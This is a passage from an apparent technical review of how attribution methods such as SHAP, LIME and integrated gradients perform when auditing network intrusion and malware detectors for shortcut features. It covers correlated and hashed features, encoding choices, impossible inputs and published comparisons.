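| q, d, p | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| d, p, q | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| d, q, p | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 11/6 | 11/6 | 14/6 |

The detector never reads q, but q gets as much credit as p. Duration's credit also rises slightly, from 2 to 14/6, because a port column now comes before it in four of the six orders, up from half.

An inexact copy of a feature the model uses can also receive credit, even if the model ignores the copy. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that returns its first feature and ignores a second, which agrees with the first only some of the time. If each feature is 1 half the time and both equal 1 in the input being explained, the second feature's conditional Shapley value is (a − ½)/2, where a is the probability that the two agree. A perfect copy gets 0.25, a copy that matches 90% of the time gets 0.20,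 and an unrelated feature gets 0.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the interventional definition by treating a model's inputs as causes of its output. Changing one input to the software leaves the others unchanged, however closely the underlying quantities are related in the world. Averaging over the background sample without conditioning corresponds exactly to this kind of change.

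Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the interventional version as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation conceptually right and the original definition wrong. They warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues against interventional Shapley values, mainly because computing them requires running the model on inputs spliced together from different examples. These inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary.

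They also show that training can hide a model's dependence on a feature. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value of sex fell to zero, but the two networks had similar conditional values. Presumably the new network inferred much of the same information from other columns.

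In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 correlated features and made 1% of the points outliers by reversing their first five features. A model detected all the outliers. An explanation counted as correct if the five reversed features had the largest attributions. Interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

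This is good evidence that interventional values can be a poor guide to why a point is unusual, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model. The researchers defined the right answer by how they generated the data, not by what the model computes.

Chen and colleagues argue that both definitions are useful. Interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They support this with two experiments:

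- They trained a logistic regression model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their means. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking.
- They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso model on it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

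The loan result was close to guaranteed, because replacing a feature with its mean in a linear model changes the score by exactly the feature's interventional value. The gene result is more informative, because the lasso had left out genes correlated with those it selected. When Chen and colleagues trained an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, the model itself spread its weight over correlated genes.

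### Which definition suits which audit

The three detectors in the table behave identically in the laboratory, but one uses only p, one uses only q, and one uses both equally. The last column gives their scores for a long connection on another network, where a harmless machine happens to use the suspicious port range.

| Detector reads | Interventional p, q, d | Conditional p, q, d | Score when p = 1, q = 0, d = 1 |
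|---|---|---|---|
| p only | 4, 0, 2 | 11/6, 11/6, 14/6 | 6 |
| p and q equally | 2, 2, 2 | 11/6, 11/6, 14/6 | 3.5 |
| q only | 0, 4, 2 | 11/6, 11/6, 14/6 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2, the first two detectors raise a false alarm and the third does not. The conditional values can't distinguish the three detectors because they depend only on scores for flows that occur in the data. Computing the interventional values involves running each detector on flows where p and q differ, so these values can distinguish them.

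Interventional values are therefore usually the better choice for someone about to install a particular detector. A shortcut fails when features that always occurred together in the laboratory occur separately, so flows with p = 1 and q = 0 matter even though, as Frye and colleagues rightly object, the training data contains none. The objection is stronger for combinations that no network can produce, such as a mean packet length above the maximum.

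Conditional values suit an audit of which columns in a dataset carry information about the label. Frye and colleagues checked this with ten yes-or-no features from a survey of drug use. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features. Conditional values can therefore approximate an ablation that retrains the model on every subset of features, provided the original model is close to the best possible one.

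Conditional attribution values can also reveal that deleting a column has not removed its information. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on four features that did not include body mass index. Body mass index still received a conditional value because it correlates with features in the model, including waist size. An auditor could likewise calculate a conditional value for a deleted address column. A large value would show that the detector's scores still vary with the address, but not that the detector reconstructs the address from other columns, because genuine evidence of an attack can also correlate with the address.

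Conditional values are much harder to calculate. With dozens of continuous features, hardly any two flows match on all the known values, so the auditor has to train another model to estimate the missing ones. That model's errors affect the attributions. Sarpong and Commey also point to an earlier catalogue of four different Shapley values for explaining models, so if an audit report gives the method only as "SHAP", readers can't tell which one the auditor calculated.

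### Correlated features in intrusion data

In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) counted strongly correlated features in two public datasets. In a 5G dataset, 15 of 91 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. In the UDP-lag part of the denial-of-service dataset CIC-DDoS2019, 30 of 77 did.

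These counts probably understate the redundancy because they use Pearson's correlation, which measures only straight-line relationships between two features. The total byte count, for example, can correlate only modestly with the packet count and with the mean packet size, even though it is exactly their product.

Subasi and colleagues trained decision trees, linear ridge classifiers and small neural networks on both datasets. They ranked features by SHAP, by permutation importance and by each model's own weights or importance scores. On the 5G data, Seq and sTtl were consistently the top two features for the trees and the ridge classifiers, and Seq was also first for the neural networks. On the UDP-lag data, the top features changed with the method and the random seed.

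Changing the neural network's batch size, its optimiser or the split between training and test data also changed the top features on the UDP-lag data. Standard performance measures differed by no more than 0.1%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts match labels and allows for unequal class sizes, differed by no more than 2%.

When features can replace one another, each training run may rely on different ones, so rankings can vary between runs even if each describes its own network correctly. The UDP-lag data also contain only 4,016 benign flows out of 674,463, which could make both the networks and their rankings less stable. Repeating the explanation for one fixed network, then comparing several networks, would separate instability in the explanation method from differences between networks.

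#### Removing the correlated features

To examine the effect of correlation directly, Subasi and colleagues removed the strongly correlated features and retrained the models. Features such as the minimum and maximum packet length then disappeared from the top of the UDP-lag rankings. A deleted feature can't appear in a ranking, so their disappearance reveals little about how correlation had divided the credit among features.

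The rule also seems too broad. As Subasi and colleagues describe it, they omitted any feature that was strongly correlated with another, which would remove both p and q instead of keeping one. The retrained detector would then lack the shortcut, so an audit of it would find nothing wrong.

#### Top features in another model

They also tested whether the three highest-ranked features from one model were enough for another. They trained a new decision tree on each set of three and counted the set as transferable if the tree's MCC reached 0.95. Only one of five sets passed on the 5G data, and four of 11 on the UDP-lag data.

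Correlation could cause some of these failures. If the top three columns are near-copies of one cue, the new tree gets little more information than one column would provide, even though the ranking could still describe the original model accurately. Conversely, three copies of a perfect shortcut would pass easily.

Feature-based explanations can be useful in shortcut audits, although Subasi and colleagues conclude that they have "no tangible practical value" for security experts. Two features in their 5G results illustrate this. The feature sTtl is the time-to-live of packets from the source, a field that revealed the sender's location in CIC-IDS-2017. Seq appears to be a running sequence number, which might reflect when a flow was recorded. Subasi and colleagues do not investigate either feature as a shortcut, but an auditor would have good reason to change both in the test data and count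 how many verdicts change.

### Attributing and ablating by group

The simplest remedy for split credit is to add the shares of correlated features. In the detector that reads p and q equally, this restores the port's total of 4. The auditor can also treat p and q as a single feature in the Shapley calculation, switching them on and off together. This also gives 4, and here the interventional and conditional values are equal because p and q always match and duration is independent of both.

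When a score depends on several features at once, adding up the attributions of the port columns p and q can give a different result from treating them as a single feature. If a detector scores 1 only when p, q and a third feature d are all 1, each feature gets 1/3, so the port columns add up to 2/3. Treated as a single feature, they get 1/2. An audit therefore has to state which calculation it used.

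For a global ranking, the auditor should add a group's signed shares within each flow before taking the absolute value. With weights of 10 and −7, this gives the port group 3 points for an attack flow, whereas adding the absolute values would give 17.

For ablation, the auditor changes or deletes the whole group at once, as with the port columns above.

#### Finding the groups

Auditors can cluster highly correlated features. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) clustered features before training and kept one from each cluster. They then measured how many of the top five features SHAP and LIME had in common.

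On synthetic data with up to 50 exact duplicates, clustering improved agreement more than any of the other five selection methods tested. A method that scored each feature separately could do worse than no selection, because it might keep ten copies of one feature. When the extra features were noise, clustering reduced agreement, since each noise feature could form its own cluster and be kept.

On three intrusion datasets, selection sometimes raised agreement slightly and sometimes lowered it. On CIC-IDS-2017, the method that raised the neural network's agreement most also lowered its macro-F1 by about 5%.

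This experiment is only indirect evidence for grouped audits. Dietz and colleagues trained new detectors on fewer features, whereas an auditor usually has to explain an existing detector with all its features. Agreement between SHAP and LIME also doesn't show that either is right.

Highly correlated features can still contain different information. Dietz and colleagues illustrate this with two such inputs, one linear and one exponential, whose sum is the target. Linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.53 with the first input alone and almost zero with both. Keeping only one feature from each correlated cluster would therefore change what the detector can learn, while grouping the features for attribution leaves the detector unchanged.

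When data contain a strong shortcut, clustering can group it with genuine evidence of an attack, because any feature that predicts the label well will correlate with the shortcut. The cluster's total credit then doesn't show which of them the detector uses. Calculating correlations separately for attacks and benign flows would often help, but it would miss the link between p and q, which are constant within each class. Pairwise clustering can also miss a substitute made up of several weakly correlated columns, so auditors need to form some groups based on how the data were recorded.

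### Removing the top features repeatedly

An auditor who repeatedly removes the top-ranked feature and retrains the model, as in Trustee's removal test, doesn't need to know the groups of correlated features in advance. With four port columns, the first round would remove duration, which ranks highest. Accuracy would then stay at 100% until the last port column was removed.

Repeatedly removing columns and retraining can expose a long series of substitutes, but each round produces a new detector. The original may have used only one of the columns that the later detectors relied on. To find out what the original used, the auditor can change all the columns that emerged during the removals together in the original's test data.

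### Preserving dependence between pairs

LIME usually perturbs each feature independently, so it creates many flows in which p and q disagree. Bacevicius, Sutiene and colleagues (2025), in *CoLIME with 2D Copulas for Reliable Local Explanations on Imbalanced Network Data*, change this step. They fit a copula, a function that describes how two features vary together, to strongly dependent pairs and draw both values from it jointly. For each other feature, they choose the distribution that best fits its values, instead of assuming a bell curve. They can also restrict the perturbed flows to a fixed distance from the explained flow. (The similarly named *CO-LIME* (2025) is a separate method.)

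Bacevicius and colleagues tested CoLIME on a merged version of CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor, and on UNSW-NB15, another intrusion dataset. Fidelity here means how closely LIME's simple model matches the detector near the explained flow. Stability means how much the top features overlap across repeated runs.

| Dataset | Increase in mean fidelity | Increase in mean stability |
|---|---|---|
| Merged CIC-IDS | 21.84–50.31% | 3.78–5.45% |
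| UNSW-NB15 | 29.28–60.24% | 1.95–2.12% |

These figures are for the most dependent feature pairs, where the method can improve fidelity most. The gains are substantial, but a better fit to realistic flows doesn't show which of two correlated features the detector uses.

If q is an exact copy of the port p and the detector reads p but not q, LIME with independent perturbations and equal weights gives p, q and d coefficients of 4, 0 and 2. If p and q always change together, the perturbed flows contain no information about which one the detector reads. CoLIME fits its explanation with ridge regression, which would split the port's coefficient evenly and give about 2, 2 and 2. Preserving the dependence therefore splits the credit again, giving some to a column the detector doesn't read, as conditional Shapley values do.

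CoLIME also preserves dependence only within pairs of features, while flow records often contain larger groups of related features, such as the minimum, mean, maximum and standard deviation of packet length. In the detector with four port columns, a copula for two of them would still let the other two vary independently. Many perturbed flows would then have copies that differ, which is the problem CoLIME is meant to solve.

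## How engineered features limit what an attribution can say

Most columns in malware and traffic data are engineered, so one number may summarize a long list of function names or several hundred packets. When such a column ranks highest in an attribution, the auditor still has to find out what in the raw data made it predictive. Because of how they are computed, these columns also constrain one another. For example, a flow's mean packet length can never exceed its maximum, but attribution methods often violate such constraints when they alter inputs.

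### Hashed features

Windows programs list the functions they import from libraries, but there are too many functions to give each its own column. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public dataset of 1.1 million programs, solves this by hashing. Its code writes each import as text, such as kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA, and a fixed formula assigns that text to one of 1,024 buckets. The detector receives only the bucket totals. Imported libraries share another 256 buckets, and exported functions share 128. If the programs import 100,000 different functions, each of the 1,024 buckets stands for about 100 of them.

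A small example with invented functions and three buckets shows what this does to an attribution.

| Function | Purpose | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| keys.dll:RecordKeys | Records what the user types | 1 |
| oldrt.dll:StartUp | Starts programs built with one old compiler | 1 |
| ui.dll:DrawButton | Draws a button | 2 |
| print.dll:OpenPrinter | Opens a printer | 3 |

Suppose a detector's score is 2b₁ − b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the totals in buckets 1 and 2, and it raises an alarm when the score is above 1. A program that imports only RecordKeys and one that imports only StartUp both score 2, and attribution with an all-zero reference gives bucket 1 all 2 points for each program. A better attribution method could not tell the two programs apart, because the detector receives identical numbers for both.

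Now suppose that one group wrote most of the malware in the collection with the old compiler. Of 1,000 malicious training programs with an entry in bucket 1, 950 import StartUp and 50 import RecordKeys. The detector learned the bucket's weight mostly from the compiler, which is an artifact. An auditor who looked for the most alarming name in the bucket would conclude that the detector recognises keyloggers.

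Hashing can also make functions cancel each other out. Anderson and Roth use scikit-learn, which by default adds 1 to the bucket for some names and subtracts 1 for others. If RecordKeys counts as +1 and StartUp as −1, a program that imports both has a total of 0 in bucket 1, the same as a program that imports neither. With an all-zero reference, bucket 1 then gets no credit.

### From a bucket back to the raw files

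Nobody can work backwards from a bucket total to the names, but anyone with the original names can hash them again. EMBER includes readable feature lists alongside the hashing code, and a SHA-256 hash, which serves as a fingerprint, for every file. An auditor can use these to trace a bucket:

1. Pick the files in which the bucket has its largest attributions.
2. Hash every function name in their import lists and keep the names that fall into the bucket.
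3. Count how many malicious and how many benign training files import each of those names.
4. Look up the fingerprints in an archive such as VirusTotal and check what else the files share, for example a compiler, a malware family or the month they first appeared.
5. Delete one name from a file's readable list, hash the list again and run the unchanged detector on the result.

In the example, the third step gives the counts of 950 and 50. In the last step, the auditor ablates one function at test time instead of a whole bucket. Deleting StartUp from a program that imports only StartUp lowers the score from 2 to 0, and so does deleting RecordKeys from a keylogger. The ablation therefore shows that the detector responds to both names, but only the counts show which one it mostly learned from. EMBER also has a column for the total number of imports, so the auditor has to lower that number too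 to keep the altered row consistent.

Tracing can fail for practical reasons. EMBER contains no program files, partly because copyright often prevents researchers from sharing harmless ones, and getting the files from VirusTotal on a large scale costs money. If a developer has kept only the hashed totals, the auditor can't recover the names.

### Averages and entropy over a flow

Averages can hide an artifact in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory's attack tool opens every connection with a 77-byte packet and then sends three 600-byte packets. The mean packet length is about 469 bytes, while harmless flows of four 600-byte packets have a mean of 600. A detector could separate the two by mean packet length, and an expert would probably accept that feature as a description of the traffic's behavior. The minimum packet length would reveal the 77-byte packet, but only if the detector used that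 feature and the attribution ranked it highly.

In CIC-IDS-2017, for example, the Heartbleed attacks show long times between packets because the attackers never closed their connections. To discover this, an auditor has to open the packet recordings for the flows with the highest attributions. The auditor needs each flow's addresses, ports and start time to find its packets, so developers should store those columns even if the detector doesn't use them.

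A more sophisticated feature is not necessarily more informative. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, add entropy features to flow records and explain the resulting detectors with SHAP. Entropy measures how varied the packets in a flow are. Measuring it properly requires the packets, so they estimate it from the standard deviation σ in the flow record:

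h = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

This formula assumes that the values follow a bell curve. A script that alternates between packets of 100 and 300 bytes produces σ = 100 and h ≈ 6.02. A flow whose packet sizes follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 bytes and the same σ also gets 6.02, although it is much less regular. Bouke and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores the mean and gives only an upper bound on the true entropy.

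Their detectors are built from decision trees, which only compare a feature with thresholds. Since the "packet-size entropy" h rises whenever the standard deviation σ rises, any threshold on h splits the flows exactly as some threshold on σ would. For such a detector, credit for h is therefore credit for σ. If the detector uses both columns, an attribution can also split the credit between them, because they are effectively copies.

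Bouke and colleagues found that SHAP rankings were similar across five training runs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. This consistency does not rule out a shortcut, since a detector can rely on the same artifact in every run. They cite an earlier audit of CIC-IDS-2017, which found that a single feature, such as a flow duration of zero, is enough to identify some of the attack types. Any rate computed by dividing by the duration would contain the same artifact.

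### Binning and encoding

Developers also choose how to encode a feature. They can keep the exact number, group numbers into bins, or create a yes-or-no column for each possible value (one-hot encoding). This choice can change the feature's rank in an attribution.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how binning age changes its importance in an XGBoost model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth when they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges, although the model was the same. In other tests they trained a new model on the binned data, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. The dataset has only eight features, so a move that large was possible only because one-hot encoding had split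 the categorical features into many columns.

They also showed how a vendor could exploit this. Their optimisation procedure searched for bin boundaries that made age look unimportant to an auditor, without retraining the model. On another census dataset, merging two racial categories into one brought the importance of race close to zero. A vendor who wanted to hide a detector's reliance on dates could likewise give the auditor start times rounded to the nearest month.

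*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) suggests that such large changes in rank are not typical. Patel trained a random forest on a similar income dataset, kept it fixed, and grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins by two methods. He explained the same 120 predictions in each of the six conditions and compared the changes with those from rerunning the explanation.

- With KernelSHAP, the typical change in the attribution of age was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change from a rerun.
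- With LIME, it exceeded the rerun change in only two of the six conditions, partly because LIME's own results vary more.
- The order of the features barely moved. The median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979, and in the typical case the top three features were the same.

Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning ages before they reach the model is equivalent to explaining the model on people whose ages have all been rounded. The new attribution therefore correctly describes how the model responds to the rounded ages rather than the original ones. An auditor can avoid this problem by requiring inputs in exactly the form that the detector receives in use.

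#### A version number in malware headers

A finer encoding can show the auditor which values of a feature matter to the model. Manai, Mejri and Fattahi (2023), in *Impact of Feature Encoding on Malware Classification Explainability*, trained XGBoost on 19,611 Windows files, first with one column per feature and then with one column per value. The header field MinorOperatingSystemVersion ranked fifth in the first model. In the second, the field's column for version 3 ranked first, while its column for version 1 was much less important. Accuracy was 99.2% with one column per feature and 98.5% with one column per value, after they had cut the data to ten features to save memory.

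Analysing the samples that share one feature value separately can reveal an artifact that affects only that value, like the remote desktop port in CTU-13. Manai and colleagues suggest doing this with the version 3 files to look for an easy rule for them. For a shortcut audit, the next step would be to check who built those files, because build tools normally fill in the version field.

Manai and colleagues say their data come from a 2015 Microsoft malware challenge, but Anderson and Roth report that the challenge dataset contains no benign files. If both are right, the 5,012 benign files in their data came from somewhere else, and the malicious and benign files may well differ in their build tools.

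### Inputs that break the features' own rules

An attribution can also be wrong because of the inputs used to compute it. LIME adds noise to each column independently, and SHAP fills the missing columns of one flow with values from another. If SHAP keeps a mean packet length of 900 bytes from the explained flow and takes a maximum of 100 bytes from a background flow, the detector scores a flow that cannot exist, because its mean exceeds its maximum. Ablation by permutation or mean replacement can also create impossible flows.

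Suppose a detector has two inputs, whether the mean packet length is above 500 bytes and whether the maximum is. It scores 0 if neither is, 1 if only the maximum is, and 4 if both are. The mean can't be above 500 if the maximum isn't, so no training data determined the score for that combination, but Shapley values still use it. The table shows how they attribute the score of 4 to the two inputs, with the case where neither is above 500 as the reference.

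| Score for the impossible flow | Credit to mean | Credit to maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

These three detectors would behave identically on any network because no flow can have a mean above its maximum. Yet the top-ranked feature is the maximum in one detector and the mean in the other two. By contrast, the two port columns in the previous section could take different values on another network.

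Integrated gradients can also evaluate a model on impossible inputs. For example, the midpoint of a straight path from a UDP flow to a TCP flow is half of each protocol. *MalMixer* (2024), which describes a method for classifying malware from few examples, lists the EMBER features that should not take in-between values, including hashed libraries and functions, version numbers, and whether the program has a signature.

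#### How common are impossible inputs for malware detectors?

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue that SHAP routinely queries malware detectors on combinations of features that no real program would have. They prove that if groups of features depend on each other, mixing groups from different files produces a distribution that differs from that of real files. They also measured this dependence in three datasets. In EMBER's 2018 version and in BODMAS, another malware collection, the byte counts, text strings and byte-entropy features were clearly correlated.

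The proof is correct but does not fully support the conclusion, because a different distribution can consist entirely of possible files in unusual proportions. For example, pairing tall people's heights with short people's weights changes the distribution, but many of the resulting combinations exist. Mohseni and colleagues did not count how many mixed rows broke a rule of the file format, or measure how much those rows changed the attributions.

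Their evidence from EMBER's 2024 version is even less relevant. They found that pairs such as headers and imports together contain information about the label that neither contains alone. This can happen even if the two are independent of each other, as in the earlier example of two random bits that predict the label only together. Swapping those bits between examples never produces an impossible pair.

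### Restricting the queries to valid rows

El-Mahmoud and colleagues propose writing the rules down and keeping the explanation method within them. They call a row rule-valid if it satisfies four sorts of rule:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted values | Durations are not negative, and each flow has one protocol |
| Order | Maximum ≥ mean ≥ minimum packet length |
| Protocol | Flags that exist only in TCP are zero for a UDP flow |
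| Derived values | The packet-length range equals the maximum minus the minimum |

The paper then proves a property called valid-query invariance. If two detectors respond identically to every rule-valid query, an explanation method that uses only such queries will give both the same explanation, provided the random draws are also the same. The proof is by induction on the queries. Both runs start with the same query and get the same reply, so the next query is also the same, and this continues until the method finishes.

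If the method sometimes leaves the valid rows, the probability that the two detectors get different explanations is at most the probability that it leaves them. For methods that use gradients, the explanations are guaranteed to match only if the detectors' gradients match as well as their scores.

The theorem would rule out the disagreement between the three detectors in the last example. It doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method that gave every detector the same fixed ranking would satisfy it too.

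#### Repairing a row

El-Mahmoud and colleagues enforce the rules by repairing rows before the detector scores them. For LIME, they draw a protocol from the training data, draw the other categorical values from flows with that protocol, add noise to the numeric values, and correct any violations. They also repair the mixed rows that KernelSHAP creates. For TreeSHAP, they supply only a background sample of benign flows and make no repairs, so it may still use impossible combinations.

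The auditor also has to choose how to repair an impossible flow. In the example, raising the maximum gives a score of 4, and lowering the mean gives 0. The mean then gets 3.5 points with the first repair and 1.5 with the second. All three detectors would get the same explanation, but which feature ranks first would depend on which repair the auditor chose. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report which columns their procedure adjusts in such cases.

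#### What changed on four datasets

The standard and restricted versions were compared on four datasets (NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018) with three types of detector (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost), which gave 12 comparisons for LIME. Repeatability is the overlap between the top features in repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets. The table shows repeatability averaged over the three detectors.

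| Dataset | Standard LIME | Restricted LIME |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The restricted version of LIME was not consistently less stable than standard LIME. In the six comparisons on the last two datasets, repeatability fell from a perfect 1.0 with standard LIME to a mean of 0.575 with the restricted version. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop and present it as variability that standard LIME had concealed. In the other six comparisons, mean repeatability rose from 0.31 to 0.58, so the restricted version was about equally repeatable in both groups.

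Perfect repeatability for three different detectors is odd for a method that uses random samples. It could happen if the score barely changed among the altered rows, so that the same few features, or the same ties, ranked first every time. The published results don't include enough information to check this.

The restriction also affected faithfulness, measured with the mean-replacement correlation described earlier. This coefficient changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the network's coefficient fell from 0.49 to −0.30, so after the restriction, features with more credit tended to matter less. In one of the five cases, the coefficient changed from slightly negative to positive.

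These reversals show that LIME's apparent quality depends heavily on how it alters rows, but they can't establish which version is better, because replacing a value with its mean can itself break the rules. SHAP was much less sensitive to this for the neural network, where its average coefficient fell by only 0.01 in the restricted version.

#### Sampling, repair and real traffic

The restricted version of LIME changed both the sampling and the repair, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The restricted version may explain a TCP flow using many UDP rows, because it draws protocols from the whole training set. A third version with the new sampling but no repair would show how much the rules contribute. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often standard LIME's samples broke the rules, and they did not publish the full list of rules for each dataset.

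A row can satisfy every order rule in the table even if real traffic could not produce it. Suppose a flow record shows two packets, with a minimum length of 40 bytes, a maximum of 900 and a mean of 500. These values are in the right order, but two packets of 40 and 900 bytes have a mean of 470. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave reconstructing real traffic from altered rows to future work.

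An auditor can avoid the gap by editing the packets and recomputing the features. Jacobs and colleagues did this when they spread out the requests in the Mirai recording, and Kitsune calculated all its statistics from the changed traffic. Repeating this for the thousands of altered rows behind each LIME explanation would be slow. An auditor can more practically use ordinary attribution to find a few suspicious columns, then test those by editing packets.

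## Testing whether attribution finds a known shortcut

An attribution audit can miss a shortcut that a detector uses, or report one that it doesn't. Audits of published detectors reveal little about how often either happens, because nobody knows in advance what those detectors rely on. To measure the two error rates, researchers need detectors whose shortcuts they already know.

An audit can find most shortcuts and still raise mostly false alarms, so both rates matter. Suppose 20 of 100 detectors rely on a shortcut, and an audit flags 16 of them along with 24 of the other 80. The audit finds 80% of the detectors that rely on a shortcut, but only 40% of its warnings (16 of 40) are correct.

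### An early comparison on security models

The first broad comparison in security had no known answers and measured other qualities. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt four published neural networks:

- Drebin+, which classifies Android apps using DREBIN's features (129,013 apps)
- Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files using 135 features (10,000 files)
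- DAMD, which reads the raw instructions of Android apps (2,123 apps)
- VulDeePecker, the vulnerability detector from the 2022 pitfall survey

They explained these networks with six methods. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP need access to a network's internals, while LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA need only its outputs. Warnecke and colleagues judged each method by six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is a test-time ablation. They removed the top-ranked features and tracked the score of the originally predicted class, so a lower area under the curve is better.
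- Sparsity measures how many attributions are close to zero. Higher values mean that an analyst has fewer features to read.
- Completeness means that the method returns a usable explanation for every input. (It has nothing to do with the sum property, which Sundararajan and colleagues also call completeness.)
- Stability is the overlap between the top features when the method explains the same input again.
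- Efficiency is the time per explanation.
- Robustness is resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to corrupt the explanation. They assessed this from earlier literature and rated all six methods weak.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity | Stability | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |
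| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 s |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |

The figures are averages over the four systems. Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for auditors without access to the network's internals. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) later tested explanation methods on three security applications and also found methods like integrated gradients effective, but found the explanations hard to act on.

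The ranking did not hold on flow records, where El-Mahmoud and colleagues found SHAP the most faithful of four methods and LIME the least. Input size may explain part of the difference. Some DAMD apps have more than 500,000 instructions, and Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME and LEMNA with only 500 altered copies per app, far too few to rank that many features reliably. SHAP's top 50 features on DAMD overlapped by less than 1% between runs.

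Warnecke and colleagues' result on completeness is probably more important for shortcut audits. Methods that alter inputs at random, such as LIME and SHAP, need some of the altered copies to change class, and Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% can be enough. Only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ reached that level, because switching off a benign app's features rarely makes it look malicious. Several shortcuts in earlier sections were cues for "benign", such as the address play.google.com and the text "Microsoft Corporation". An auditor who uses LIME or SHAP on benign samples could get an empty explanation for the samples where the detector relies on such a cue.

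Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst would. Their introduction claims that all four systems had features unrelated to security, but their detailed discussion names artifacts in only three:

- In Mimicus+, the number of trailer sections and of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF
- In Drebin+, the combination of touchscreen support, a launcher entry and internet permission, which counted towards "benign"
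- In VulDeePecker, semicolons, brackets and equality signs

For DAMD, the top-ranked instructions matched malicious behaviour. In the GoldDream malware family, they came from the code that intercepts text messages and calls.

None of the three suspected artifacts has been confirmed or ruled out as a shortcut. The Drebin+ features, for example, are common in both classes. With an all-zero reference, a feature that nearly every app has can receive credit even if it doesn't help separate the classes. The same can happen with constant bytes in the DOS header.

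### SHAP and minimal explanations in 5G networks

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared SHAP with a logic-based method, VoTE-XAI, on XGBoost detectors for three 5G datasets. VoTE-XAI looks for a small set of feature values that guarantees the detector's verdict. It starts with all of a flow's values fixed, then releases one feature at a time. If the verdict stays the same for every value the released features could take, VoTE-XAI leaves the feature out of the explanation. Otherwise, it fixes the feature again. The resulting set is minimal, since releasing any remaining feature would remove the guarantee.

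The port-and-duration detector, f = 3p + d + 2pd, raises an alarm when its score exceeds 2. For a long connection from the laboratory's port range, p = 1 is a complete explanation of the alarm, because it guarantees a score of at least 3. This explanation omits duration, although duration's Shapley value is 2 of the score's 6 points.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explained 268 correct alerts.

| Dataset | Features | Features with positive SHAP values | Features in one minimal explanation |
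|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

VoTE-XAI's lists were shorter, but the comparison favours it because the SHAP count includes features with tiny shares. VoTE-XAI was also faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per explanation against 0.03 for SHAP. But an alert can have hundreds of minimal explanations. Finding them all took about 17 hours per attack class on the largest dataset, so Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani set a one-hour limit.

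The two methods often disagreed. On 5G-NIDD, a time-to-live field for packets from the destination was in 83% to 99% of the minimal explanations for several attacks, but its mean SHAP value was zero for most of those attacks. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani disregarded negative SHAP values, so the field may have counted against the alert in some of the cases where its mean was zero.

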